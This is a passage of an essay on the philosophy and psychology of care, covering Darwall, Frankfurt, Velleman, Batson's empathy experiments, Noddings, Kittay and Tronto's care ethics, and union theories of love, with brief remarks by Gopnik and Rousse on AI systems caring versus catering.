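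Darwall adds that a person who cares about someone sees that person as *worth* caring about. Suppose a man quarrels with his brother and eventually stops caring what happens to him. If the brother then falls ill, the man still has a reason to help, although he may no longer feel it. On Darwall's view, the reason comes from the brother's worth, so it can outlast the affection. Seeing someone as worth caring about also distinguishes caring about a person from merely minding about a thing. A man may care intensely whether his shirts are ironed, but he has no concern for the shirts. Darwall goes on to define welfare in terms of care, which is more controversial.

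### Frankfurt on love and the will

Harry Frankfurt places love mainly in the will. *What Can We Learn about Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account* (McKeever, 2019) sets out four features that he considers necessary to love of any kind.

Love is, most basically, disinterested concern for the beloved's well-being. In McKeever's example, if Josie loves Jason for his money, she doesn't love him. Frankfurt sees a possible objection. He believes that people need to love something in order to enjoy living, so Josie's love for Jason could seem self-interested because it gives her something she needs. He answers, as Butler would have, that she gets this benefit only by being devoted to Jason for his own sake, so her interest is served by "nothing other than" her selflessness.

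Love is also for a particular person. Someone who gives money to a homeless woman may be disinterested, but any other homeless person would probably have done as well. If Josie loves Jason, she won't exchange him for his brother Jerry, who is funnier and more active in politics, or even for an exact duplicate of Jason. Frankfurt explains this by distinguishing what makes someone describable from what makes them nameable. A woman who lost her memory and whose looks and personality changed would no longer fit her old description, but she would still be the same individual. This may be why people asked why they love someone tend to run out of reasons quickly and say that they just do.

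On Frankfurt's account, the lover identifies with the beloved and shares in the beloved's successes and losses. McKeever points out that this seems to conflict with disinterested concern, because if Josie loves Jason, his successes are also good for her, so she has another way to benefit. Following Butler, one can reply that Jason's success pleases Josie because she already wanted it for him. Frankfurt's lover also remains a separate person with concerns of her own, unlike the lovers in some versions of the union view.

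Love is not under immediate voluntary control. A serial killer's wife may be horrified by what he did and believe that she should stop loving him, yet be unable to bring herself to stop. Frankfurt calls this constraint, which is neither logical nor physical, a volitional necessity. He denies that it makes lovers unfree, because people have desires about their own desires. A heroin addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. A mother angry with her son may feel torn between scolding him and being kind to him, but if she loves him wholeheartedly, she doesn't want to be rid of her love, so she experiences acting on it as acting freely. The killer's wife is a harder case, because her love seems similar to the addict's craving. Frankfurt could reply that believing she should stop loving him is different from wanting to stop.

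Frankfurt and Darwall disagree about whether frustrated desire can explain grief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on views like Frankfurt's, emotions are consequences of desires. A lover can be crushed when things go badly for the beloved, just as anyone can be crushed when a strong desire is frustrated. Darwall thinks a frustrated desire produces only disappointment. Ordinary experience seems to favour Darwall. An architect who loses a commission she badly wanted and a woman whose husband is dying may both be devastated, but the wife is devastated for her husband. Frankfurt might answer that the difference is in what each woman desires.

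### Velleman's troublesome relative

Velleman thinks that Frankfurt and most other philosophers of love share a mistake with Freud. Freud treated love as a drive, which aims at relief from a persistent inner tension, so whoever provides the relief is a replaceable means to it. These philosophers have replaced Freud's sexual aim with kinder ones, such as helping the beloved or being with them, but they still describe love as a desire for some result. Velleman holds that love is directed at the beloved and does not aim at any result.

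His best-known counterexample is a relative, such as a meddlesome aunt or a cranky grandfather, whom someone loves dearly but can't stand to be with. He also believes divorcing parents who tell their children that they still love each other but cannot live together. These cases show that love doesn't require wanting someone's company, but not that love can exist without concern. A nephew who dreads his aunt's visits may still very much want her hip operation to succeed.

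Velleman argues against the view that love is concern mostly by appealing to what love feels like. When he thinks of a close friend or a former teacher, he feels love but no urge to do anything for them, though he would do them a favour if they asked. He thinks a person would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare" if their love consisted of urges to care, share, please and impress.

Velleman bases his own account of love on Kant, who held that people have dignity, a value that doesn't allow one person to be exchanged for another as goods with a price can be. Kant described respect as an awareness of this value that stops us from using people merely as means. Velleman suggests that love is also an awareness of this value, but one that lowers our emotional defences. He identifies the value with a person's capacity to care about things reflectively, so in loving people we respond to their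 own capacity for love. Once a lover's defences are down, sympathy and a readiness to help usually follow, but hurt, anger and even hatred may follow too. The response also depends on the relationship, so a teacher who loves a student may show it by keeping a professional distance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a good reply for defenders of robust concern, which is that the nephew's concern for his aunt is present but outweighed by a stronger desire to avoid her. That would explain why there is something uncomfortable about loving a person and not wanting to help them, which is harder to explain if love has no connection with wanting to help. Concern can also be a disposition to watch for occasions when help is needed, without feeling like an urge, and Velleman's willingness to do his friends a favour sounds like a mild case of it. Neera Badhwar raises a different difficulty,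 that people go on loving the dead, whom nobody can benefit. The encyclopedia answers that the desire to help them turns into a wish.

Someone could say that concern was "present but outweighed" in any nephew, even one who felt nothing, but his reactions can help test the claim. If he hears that his aunt has fallen on the stairs and is neither upset nor inclined to telephone, there is little reason to think he had any concern for her. There is also little reason to think he loved her, even on Velleman's theory, because a person whose defences were down would presumably feel something.

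Velleman also has trouble explaining why people love only a few others, given that everyone has the same worth. He says that some people happen to express their worth in ways that a particular lover responds to. The encyclopedia's objection is that this might explain a person's love but couldn't justify it, and many people want both an explanation and a justification. It cites Neil Delaney's observation that you want your lover to go on loving you if you become a schmuck, but also want a lover who would never love a schmuck.

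Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, defend the connection between love and care by drawing on the Danish thinkers Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup. Human beings depend on one another, and Løgstrup observed that we never deal with other people without holding something of their lives in our hands, even if it is only a passing mood. Stern and Watts argue that loving attention to someone must therefore include awareness of what that person needs, and that this calls for a response. They believe love can aim at someone's good without encroaching on that person, which Ebels-Duggan and Velleman both worry it may do. Kierkegaard's way of avoiding encroachment relies on each person's relationship with God, which limits its appeal, although Løgstrup tried to develop a version in purely human terms.

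Velleman seems right that a loving person need not constantly want to do things for people. His claim that love needs no concern at all is less convincing.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Whether anyone helps another person for that person's sake is partly a question for psychology. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit someone else. According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern (feelings such as compassion and tenderness for someone in need) produces altruistic motivation.

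In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues tested whether empathic concern leads people to help others for those others' own sake. They reasoned that a person who helps to end her own distress can end it equally well by leaving, if leaving is easy, but a person who wants the victim's suffering to stop cannot achieve that by leaving. An easy escape should therefore reduce helping among people who are mainly distressed, but not among those who feel empathic concern.

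The participants were female students. Each watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while working on a task. Elaine was an actor on videotape. She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked whether the participant would be willing to take Elaine's place. Some participants expected to watch only the first two trials, which were now over, so they could refuse and leave. The others knew that if they refused they would have to watch the rest.

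In the first experiment, with 44 women, the researchers varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were like or unlike her own. In the second, with 48, they gave everyone a placebo pill. Participants who heard that the pill caused uneasiness could blame it for their distress, so they tended to interpret their reaction to Elaine as concern. Those who heard that it caused warm feelings tended to interpret their reaction as distress.

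| Experiment and group | Took Elaine's place when escape was easy | Took Elaine's place when escape was hard |
|---|---|---|
| First: Elaine seemed unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| First: Elaine seemed like the participant | 91% | 82% |
| Second: mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second: mainly empathic concern | 83% | 58% |

In both experiments, when leaving was easy, most of the women with more empathy stayed to help and most of those with little empathy did not. The results are hard to explain if everyone helped only to get away from an unpleasant sight. Still, each percentage comes from just 11 or 12 women, and the hypothesis doesn't explain the drop to 58% in the last row, which may be due to chance.

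A participant who expected to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving the room might also have helped in order to spare herself the memory. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this explanation in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* by leading some people to believe that they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. Empathic concern still led to helping, which counts against the explanation.

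### Cialdini's rival explanation

Other egoistic motives could have been at work. Batson and other researchers ran further experiments on whether people with empathic concern help to avoid disapproval, guilt or shame, to cheer themselves up, or to share in the victim's joy, and they reported evidence against each explanation. In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues acknowledged in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that this record was impressive, but objected that the experiments tested the motives one at a time and in different situations. If one experiment shows that guilt doesn't explain helping, and another shows that sadness doesn't, sadness could still explain the helping in the first.

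Cialdini and colleagues also proposed a new rival to the altruistic explanation of helping, based on what they called "oneness", or seeing more of oneself in another person. The conditions that produce empathic concern, such as closeness and taking the other person's perspective, may also produce oneness. People who feel it can still tell another person's pain from their own, but if the boundary between self and other blurs, helping the other person is partly helping oneself. Cialdini and colleagues called such help "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic because they thought the contrast between selfish and selfless no longer applied.

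In their first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from none to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their feelings and their sense of oneness with the person. For oneness, they chose among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and said how far they would call themselves and the other person "we". Willingness to help correlated at 0.45 with empathic concern and at 0.76 with oneness. Empathic concern no longer predicted helping once oneness was taken into account. Oneness uniquely explained 30% of the variation in helping, and concern uniquely explained less than 0.5%.

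A second study, in which the person had died and left two children without a home, showed the same pattern. So did a third, with 263 students, which used both earlier situations and added a smaller one, needing to make a phone call. The pattern held even among students who had described a near stranger, the kind of person for whom Batson had usually tried to arouse concern.

These results are consistent, but they concern what students said they would do, and no student actually had to help. The students also answered the question about helping before they rated their empathic concern, so the ratings may partly reflect the answers they had just given. Cialdini and colleagues reply that their method reproduced the familiar link between empathic concern and helping, including after they allowed for distress and sadness. The case of the orphans raises another difficulty. The person the students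 had described was dead, and the help would go to the children. A sense of unity with the parent doesn't obviously make helping the children a way of helping oneself.

Joshua May argues that the merging explanation fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments show. If a helper literally believed that she was the victim, her motive might be egoistic, but hardly anyone believes this. If she only sees something of herself in the victim, it doesn't follow that she wants relief for herself. A retired nurse who sees her younger self in an exhausted trainee may help because of the resemblance and still be acting for the trainee's sake. This is a strong objection to treating oneness as hidden self-interest, but a sense of connection may still motivate people to help more than tender feelings do.

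Cialdini and colleagues quote Batson and Shaw as doubting that self and other ever really merge, "except perhaps in some mystical states". Batson, Sager and colleagues replied with new experiments in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* (1997). Students heard about a young woman in need who attended either their own university or a rival one. Those who imagined her feelings were more willing to help, and the researchers found that merging did not explain the effect. Cialdini's side responded in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that Batson's group had not measured alternative explanations properly. Using new data and reanalyses of old data, they argued that overlap between self and other explains more demanding help, while empathy by itself leads at best to superficial help.

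Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reviewed the experiments in 2010 and concluded that Batson's work had advanced the debate considerably without settling it. More recently, psychologists repeated one of the 1986 experiments on social disapproval, with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and considered the replication partly successful. They were still unsure when taking someone's perspective leads people to help and how far the findings apply beyond the female undergraduates of the original study.

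Part of that uncertainty concerns a method common to many of these experiments. Researchers often ask one group to imagine how a victim feels and another to stay objective, then treat the first group as having extra empathy. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many such experiments and found that people told to imagine the victim's feelings did not reliably feel more concern than people given no instructions. The difference between the imagining and objective groups came mainly from the instruction to stay objective, which reduced concern. If so, many participants were already concerned about a stranger before being asked to imagine the stranger's feelings.

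## Care as attention and response to need

Hume, Frankfurt and Darwall give different accounts of what goes on inside a person who cares about someone. Care ethicists think these accounts leave out an essential part of caring, which is whether it reaches the other person. A helper might feel for Ana and sincerely want her to be well, but in their view the caring is incomplete if she receives none of it.

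The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits this approach mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who both accused traditional moral theory of male bias. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Gilligan criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which ranked people higher the more they reasoned from impartial principles. She found that women deciding about abortion tended to think about the particular people involved and how to avoid hurting them. She described a separate path of development in which a woman first looks after herself, then equates goodness with self-sacrifice, and finally counts herself among the people she should not hurt.

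### Taking in another person

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) starts from two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The carer must first give the other person a kind of attention that Noddings calls engrossment. She distinguishes it from empathy in the dictionary sense of projecting oneself into someone else, because a person who asks "How would I feel in such a situation?" is still consulting herself. This is a fair objection to much of what Smith describes. Noddings wants the carer to set her own analysis aside and take in the other person's view. According to *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, she later preferred to call this "sympathy", meaning feeling with someone.

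In her example, she is at lunch with colleagues when one she doesn't much respect starts to talk, unusually openly, about how the wartime navy treated him and how that led him to become a teacher. She would have behaved differently in his place, but this doesn't seem to matter, because for a moment she feels what he says he felt. Her professional opinion of him stays the same, but she is now ready to care about him, which she was not before.

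Noddings asks how she can know that she has really received her colleague, and answers that receiving someone isn't a matter of knowledge. She compares it to having a pain in her mouth and calling it toothache, where she may be wrong about the tooth but not about the pain. The comparison isn't convincing, because a pain doesn't have to match anything, whereas a feeling she has taken in from her colleague ought to match something in him, and it wouldn't if he had made his story up. Noddings does allow that people can fail to receive one another. Her description of a mother with a crying baby offers a better safeguard against error. The mother comforts the baby first, then watches for a drawn-up knee or a sucked fist to find out what is wrong.

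Good intentions can get in the way of this attention. Noddings imagines a teacher who loves mathematics and decides to help a pupil who hates it to love it too. The teacher has evidence that children who enjoy a subject do better. Noddings thinks the boy has now become an object of study. A caring teacher would try to see mathematics as he does, as bleak, scary and boring, and look with him for a reason to learn it that he could accept. He might not find one, and the teacher would rather he rejected the subject honestly than pretended.

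### From attention to action

Once the carer has taken in the other's situation, her motives shift, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. The carer's "motive energy" flows towards the other person "and perhaps, although not necessarily, toward his ends". A carer in this sense is therefore not simply obedient. The teacher can work on the boy's behalf without adopting his wish to drop the subject. In her later *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings says that a carer may disapprove of what someone is trying to do, or lack the means to help, but will try to answer in a way that maintains the relation between them.

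Noddings expects caring to lead to action, but she doesn't think anyone could list the right actions. If a man pays for his mother's nursing home but never visits, writes or telephones, most people would still say he doesn't care. A man in love with a woman who is married to someone else may stay away from her sickbed because his arrival would cause her trouble, and so care for her without doing anything that others can see.

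Noddings offers outsiders two rough signs of caring. The action should be reasonably likely to do the other person good, and it should vary with the person and the circumstances. She suspects that people who act by fixed rules mainly want credit for caring. That suspicion is too harsh on some good carers. A night nurse who turns her patients every two hours is preventing bedsores, and her patients would be worse off if she improvised. Noddings admits that the signs are fallible. She is more persuasive about what happens when groups take over the caring. "I must do something" becomes "Something must be done", people discuss who should do it, and their attention moves from the person to the problem.

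### The other person's part

According to Noddings, W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X, in the way described above, and X recognises that W does. X can recognise this without being grateful or saying anything. A baby may show recognition by smiling and wriggling, a patient by sighing with relief, and a student by happily following up an idea that the teacher encouraged.

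In another of her examples, a mother waits anxiously for two children who come home late on different evenings. One sees her worry at once, apologises, and starts telling her what a good time he had. The other gives an accurate account of the traffic. The mother can't help feeling closer to the first, who has made it easier for her to care for him by showing her what delights him. She must not demand such a response from either child, but a carer who never gets one may wear out, and her concern for the other person can turn into worry about her own burdens.

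The philosopher Eva Kittay goes further than Noddings. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, quotes her as writing that until another person takes up what we do as care, our actions "are not yet care". Kittay treats "care" as an achievement word, like "cure". Just as a doctor has cured a patient only if the patient gets well, someone has cared for a person only if that person receives the effort as care. Her example is someone who waters a plant with a clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. The plant dies, and Kittay thinks nobody would call this care, however kindly it was meant. She allows that people whose efforts fail only because nobody takes them up may deserve praise for altruism or good-heartedness, but not as carers.

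Bennett replies that doctors can cure a man of pneumonia while he is in a coma, so the comparison with curing doesn't support requiring the recipient to recognise the care. The plant case doesn't support it either, because a person may be comforted to see that someone tried, as Kittay herself says, but a plant gets nothing from good intentions. Bennett prefers to treat care as a matter of degree, so that a clumsy or unnoticed effort can be care without being good care.

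This is a strong objection to Kittay. If a woman sits up for three nights with her delirious father, keeps him from falling and gets him to drink, it would be odd to tell her that she hadn't cared for him just because he took her for a burglar. Bennett makes the same objection to Noddings, but less fairly. Noddings's definition treats "W cares for X" as a separate condition, which W can meet even when X notices nothing. Noddings says that this lets her claim to care for someone while admitting that the relation is incomplete.

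The recipient's response is some of the best evidence a carer can get, but it can mislead. Noddings describes people who act as though they are cared for when they don't feel that they are, sometimes to protect the supposed carer. If a boy's grandmother gives him an itchy jumper and he wears it every Sunday, she has every reason to think he likes it. A helper who aimed at such signs would in effect be seeking thanks. Kittay's view partly avoids this problem because she holds that the purpose of care is the other person's flourishing, and that being received as care is only part of achieving it.

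### Tronto's phases

The political theorist Joan Tronto describes care as a process that may involve many people. In 1990, she and Berenice Fisher defined care to include everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible, a definition Tronto repeats in *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010). They divided the process into four phases. In *Caring Democracy* (2013), Tronto described the moral quality that belongs to each and added a fifth phase for democratic societies.

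| Phase | What happens | Moral quality | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness | The helper sees Ana grip the chair as she stands up |
| Caring for | Someone takes responsibility for meeting it | Responsibility | The helper offers to arrange a call to the doctor |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence | The doctor finds a dose that suits her |
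| Care-receiving | The recipient responds, and someone judges how well the care worked | Responsiveness | The helper asks a week later whether she is still dizzy |
| Caring with | People share out care in keeping with justice, equality and freedom | Plurality, communication, trust, respect and solidarity | Neighbours with no helper can get the same attention |

Tronto counts competence as a moral quality, though people usually think of it as a skill, because someone who takes on a need and then does the work badly has let the other person down. Tronto's phases of care also show where care can fail when different people carry them out. A hospital may have attentive nurses and excellent surgeons, yet nobody may ask patients, once they are home, how they are managing the stairs.

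Tronto requires some response in the fourth phase of care but lets other people supply it when the recipient can't. She also doesn't reserve the word "care" for good care. She cites Uma Narayan's observation that the British justified their rule in India to themselves in the language of care, as a way of civilising and improving Indians. Anyone who defined care as good by nature would have trouble describing this.

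She also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Kari Waerness between necessary care, which people can't provide for themselves, and personal service, which they could. A husband who expects his wife to clean up after him gets personal service. The work may be the same, but someone giving care has more power than the recipient, while someone giving service takes orders from a more powerful recipient. Ana's helper gives her service when he collects a parcel she could have collected herself. When he notices that she is unsteady, he is caring for her, and he has some power over her that he didn't have when he collected the parcel.

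### Where Darwall disagrees

Darwall treats care as an attitude one person has towards another, so Tom's sister cares about Tom even if he never finds out. Noddings would agree that she cares but deny that she and Tom are in a caring relation. So far, Darwall and Noddings may differ only in terminology.

Darwall and Noddings differ more seriously about what happens when affection ends. In Darwall's example, a man who has stopped caring about his brother still has a reason to help when the brother falls ill, because of the brother's worth. Noddings distinguishes natural caring, in which a parent gets up for a crying baby because she wants to, from ethical caring, which takes effort. In ethical caring, people remember their best moments of caring and being cared for, and act so as to remain someone who cares. She writes that if she does something for a person she can't bear, it is because she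 cares about her own "ethical self". Smith gave much the same explanation for the European's horror at the idea of sacrificing millions of lives to save his finger. Concern for one's own character is quite a plausible explanation of how the man gets himself to the hospital, but it seems that his reason for going should concern his brother rather than himself.

Darwall also thinks that anyone can ask what it makes sense to want for Ana, for her sake. Noddings holds that people identify needs within caring encounters, so a stranger reasoning from a distance would be poorly placed to judge what Ana needs. The Chinese-language article *關懷倫理學的規範性* ("The Normativity of Care Ethics") says that care ethics strongly influenced Darwall and the philosopher Michael Slote, but that both try to absorb it into an impartial moral system. It reports that Virginia Held defends care ethics as a theory that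 no such system can absorb. Darwall and Noddings could both be right about Ana's needs. Talking to Ana may be the only good way to find out what is good for her, even if talking isn't what makes it good for her.

### Helping people run their own lives

Noddings's teacher had no fixed result in mind for the boy who hated mathematics. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes raising children in a similar way. Parents pass on their values but also give children a protected place to experiment, and the children may end up changing or rejecting those values. She thinks this is caregiving working as it should, because each generation faces a somewhat different world and needs goals that suit it. Teachers and therapists also help people form their own aims. Gopnik offers caregiving as a human precedent for giving an intelligent machine good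 goals when its makers can't foresee every situation it will meet.

Carers do aim at some outcomes, so the claim that they don't is too strong if taken literally. Parents firmly aim for their children to survive, and usually for them to learn to read. But these are mostly things a child will need whatever they later decide to do. A parent who insists on reading leaves the child far more choices than one who insists on medical school.

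The idea needs some adjustment for people who already have their own aims or who are losing their abilities. A hospice nurse is not preparing her patient for independence, but she can still ask whether he wants the window open and wait for a slow answer, even though deciding for him would be quicker.

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, uses Gopnik's work to contrast caring with catering. A system caters when it gives people what they ask for or what their past choices suggest they want. Rousse thinks that most current AI systems do this, and that people who rely on them may lose the ability to care about things. He breaks that ability down into four skills:

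- letting unexpected things strike one as important
- putting a vague concern into words
- committing oneself without a guarantee
- making and keeping promises with other people

If a woman uneasy about her job has a machine write her complaint, she may never work out what was bothering her. Rousse thinks a better system would help her find the words herself.

Caring in Rousse's sense differs from concern for a person. He calls it morally neutral and says that drug cartels care about their operations. A machine could give a user practice in all four skills without wanting anything for that user's sake, and a good coach might do the same for the fee. The contrast between caring and catering can also mislead. Friends who bring a widow dinner on the night of the funeral, without first asking her to articulate her needs, may be catering to her, but it is still the caring thing to do. A year later,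 if she wants to learn to cook the meals her husband used to make, they would do better to help her cook than to bring her dinner.

### Who ends up doing the work

Critics of care ethics have long worried that it praises women for work that others exploit. If caring means putting one's own projects aside, the person who gives up most may look like the best carer. Tronto quotes the philosopher Maureen Sander-Staudt, who points out that privileged people often flourish because poorer women do their tedious and dirty care work, and that a community may judge both groups virtuous.

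Gilligan had already partly answered this objection by treating self-sacrifice as a stage to grow out of. Noddings replies that the roles of carer and cared-for aren't fixed. In a mature relationship each person cares for the other at different times, and a professional woman owes a caring attitude to the childminder she employs. Noddings also separates caring, which is a way of treating people, from caregiving, which is work that someone can do coldly or for bad pay.

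People can't take turns caring for each other when one of them is unable to give care. Kittay draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and will always depend on others. Wu, in *Dependency and Equality*, a study of Kittay's book *Love's Labor* (1999), concludes that society should fully support people who care for dependents like her. Tronto asks who gets out of caring. She describes social "passes" that excuse people from it, for example because they earn money or look after their own families. She is wary of calling carers altruistic, because this makes an unequal division of labour look like a set of personal choices.

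These replies answer the objection, but they draw on ideas about justice that aren't contained in a relation between two people. A wife could attend to her husband for forty years, and he could respond warmly, but Noddings's two conditions wouldn't imply that he should have done some of the washing. According to White's *Love First*, most care ethicists accept that care can't be the foundation of all ethics.

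### People far away

In 1984 Noddings wrote that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because her caring could not be completed in them unless she abandoned people she already had to care for. She thought that claiming to care for everyone would reduce caring to talk. But her conclusion doesn't follow. If the children can't respond to her, she may not be able to have a caring relation with them, but she might still owe them help, because their hunger is just as bad without that relation.

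Noddings's later essay gives a better answer. She distinguishes caring-for, which is face to face, from caring-about, which is being moved by the needs of people one will never meet. (Tronto uses the same two phrases for phases of a single process.) Noddings still rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that people in rich countries do wrong if they give less than 1% of their income to relieve the worst poverty, since families also have to pay college fees and look after sick parents. She even defends an owner who spends hundreds of dollars on an operation for the family dog when the money could have saved a child abroad, because the owner took on responsibility for the dog. She proposes that governments raise the money for aid through taxes, since they can give more steadily than households and can support people on the spot who can find out what others need.

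This deals fairly well with the practical side. Tax money can buy food even if the taxpayer isn't engrossed in anyone. But voters would have to want the tax, and Noddings herself ties human altruism to family and nearness. Tronto calls this danger parochialism and thinks people have to guard against it through politics. Parochialism matters less for a carer who has only one person to look after.

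### Who decides what someone needs

Tronto names paternalism as the other great danger of care, where carers come to assume they know better than the people they look after. Experts may have their own purposes in defining a need. People who depend on others often seem incompetent to those around them, so strangers talk to adults in wheelchairs as if they were children. An institution that treats needs as settled in advance will probably get them wrong and do harm.

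Noddings gives the example of someone who cheerfully pays a poor family's back rent and buys their food, when the family would rather support themselves, perhaps without quite admitting it. She recommends attending to the needs people express as well as the needs others assume they have. She contrasts teachers who decide what all their students must learn before meeting them with teachers who listen and base part of their teaching on what the students say they need. Both kinds of teacher may be conscientious and want the best for the class.

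Much paternalism comes from not knowing what people want or why, so listening would prevent a good deal of it, but not all. Tronto points out that what disadvantaged people say they need may result from manipulation, as when a man who has never known a decent landlord asks only for a bucket to put under the leak. Carers also sometimes listen properly and still disagree. Noddings accepts that loving parents can't always do what pleases their children. Kittay, in a passage that Bennett quotes, says that carers must refuse to take part in behaviour they know to be immoral, but that rule doesn't cover a wish that could harm only the person who has it.

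Suppose Ana's helper has listened to her, understands how tired she is of tablets, and still thinks she should take them. Noddings would want him to answer in a way that preserves their relation. He could cancel the refill and tell her he is worried, or gently refuse to cancel it and stay to talk.

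## Making another's welfare part of one's own

Noddings's carer takes in another person's view of things, but the two still have separate lives and can want different things. Other writers think love, or at least one kind of love, makes people's interests less separate. Philosophers who hold the union view describe a good that two people share, and economists who study families describe two people whose welfare rises and falls together. Both offer an answer to the egoist, since on their accounts what happens to a person you love also happens, in part, to you.

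### The friend as another self

Aristotle called a good person's friend "another self". The philosopher Jennifer Whiting reports that Terence Irwin reads this as treating a friend's activities as an extension of one's own. Whiting thinks Aristotle meant something weaker. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he lists what people commonly say about friends: a friend does you good and wants you to exist, both for your sake, spends time with you, chooses the same things, and shares your pains and joys. Aristotle then argues that a decent person has the same attitudes toward herself. Nothing on the list requires friends to think of themselves as one person.

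Aristotle's examples support Whiting's reading. He says that wanting someone to exist, for that person's own sake, is typical of mothers and of friends who have quarrelled and may now avoid each other. He also mentions mothers who give their children to others to raise and are content to see them do well, even though the children don't know them. It would be odd to deny that such a mother loves her child, though the two have no shared life and could hardly be said to have formed a union.

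The idea of two people literally becoming one comes from a story in Plato's *Symposium*. Aristophanes, the comic playwright, says that human beings used to be round, with four arms, four legs and two faces. The gods cut them in half for their arrogance, and each half now longs for the other. Schmidt (2017), in *Are Lovers Ever One?*, traces the union theory back to this speech and considers three things the theory could mean. Lovers might merge into a single new being, as hydrogen and oxygen combine to make water, but they plainly remain two people. They might only strive to merge, but it would be strange for love to be a wish for something impossible that would also end one's own existence. Or they might remain two people and also form something further, as musicians form an orchestra that any of them can leave. Schmidt thinks only this last version is worth defending.

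### Pooling welfare and decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Roger Scruton as writing in 1986 that love exists as soon as "all distinction between my interests and your interests is overcome". If a couple who loved each other in this way had to choose between her new job in Leeds and his friends in Bristol, they would ask what was good for them as a couple and act for the sake of both, rather than weigh her interests against his. One person can't create this shared concern alone, however strong the feeling, so a man who has secretly adored a colleague for ten years doesn't yet love her in Scruton's sense.

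On Robert Nozick's (1989) account, even a secret admirer can be in love, because being in love requires only wanting to form a "we" with a particular person and wanting that person to want it too. When two people form a "we", they pool their well-being, so that how well life goes for one depends on how well it goes for the other. They also pool some of their decision-making rights, so neither can make certain decisions alone. On this view, a husband has no right to accept a job abroad without asking his wife, even if accepting it is a good choice.

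The couple also want other people to see them as a couple, and they divide tasks. Nozick imagines someone who finds an interesting article and leaves it for his partner, who would enjoy it more, because it is enough for the "we" if one of them reads it. *The Metaphysics of Love* (Heaton and Roige Mas, 2014), an annotated bibliography, notes that Nozick's couple also differs from larger groups in that a man who replaces his wife is in a new couple, while a society remains the same society when its members change.

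Shared decisions are the most distinctive part of Nozick's view, since Frankfurt's lover can be devoted to someone without gaining any say in that person's life. Sharing suits some decisions better than others. It seems right that neither spouse should sell the house alone, but it is less clear that Ana's husband, if she had one, should have a say in decisions about her tablets. Nozick's view allows for this difference, since he says only that lovers transfer *some* of their rights.

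### If your interests are mine

Most people would say that a woman who gives her husband one of her kidneys has given something up for him. But if their interests are no longer distinct at all, she has given up no more than she would by moving money from her current account to her savings.

Alan Soble objects to the union view that if lovers' interests have merged, neither can be concerned for the other for the *other's* sake, and both self-sacrifice and selfishness become impossible. A husband who spent the couple's savings on a boat that only he sails could not be accused of neglecting his wife's interests, because all her interests would also be his.

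Critics also say that merged lovers lose autonomy, or control over what they do and who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nozick seems to welcome some of this loss, while Fisher, another union theorist, accepts it more reluctantly. Robert Solomon calls the tension between union and autonomy "the paradox of love", but Soble replies that naming the problem does not address it.

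Some union theorists see it as an advantage of their view that the beloved's interests become the lover's own. They want to explain how anyone can care about another person, and self-interest seems to need no explanation. Whiting objected in 1991 that explaining love this way was "unnecessary and potentially objectionable colonization" of the other person. The lover would be looking after the beloved as a possession.

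She thinks it unnecessary because people often care about others without regarding them as parts of themselves. A step-parent or teacher, for example, may put a child first. People can find that they count someone's interests among their own, as they do with a dog or a local team. If their attachment explains why they do this, claiming that they and the other person are one doesn't help explain it.

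Whiting's example of a father and daughter shows what is objectionable about thinking of another person as an extension of oneself. The father is a stockbroker who values financial security, and his daughter, in her late teens, wants to become a professional philosopher. He would also benefit if she stayed at home to help look after her brother, who has cognitive difficulties. If he thought of her as an extension of himself, he could easily mistake his own plans for what is good for her. Whiting says that he has to detach himself from what he wants for her to see what she wants for herself, and to judge whether she would later regret leaving her brother.

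Whiting takes this ideal of attention from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who called it "unselfing". Murdoch describes brooding on an injury to her prestige when she suddenly notices a kestrel outside her window. For a moment she thinks only of the bird, and when she returns to her grievance it matters less. If love is like this, it turns the lover's attention away from herself, so an account of love is mistaken to start by enlarging the self to include the beloved.

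An egoist could still say that the lover acts to spare herself pain. Whiting considers this reply in the case of Sethe, the escaped slave in Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, who kills her small daughter so that slave-catchers cannot take the child back to the plantation. Whiting answers, much as Butler does, that the thought of her daughter's life there could pain Sethe so much only if she already cared about the child. But Whiting doesn't recommend unselfing to everyone. Sethe has spent her life serving first her masters and then her children, and by the end of the novel she needs someone to persuade her that she matters too.

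### A federation of two

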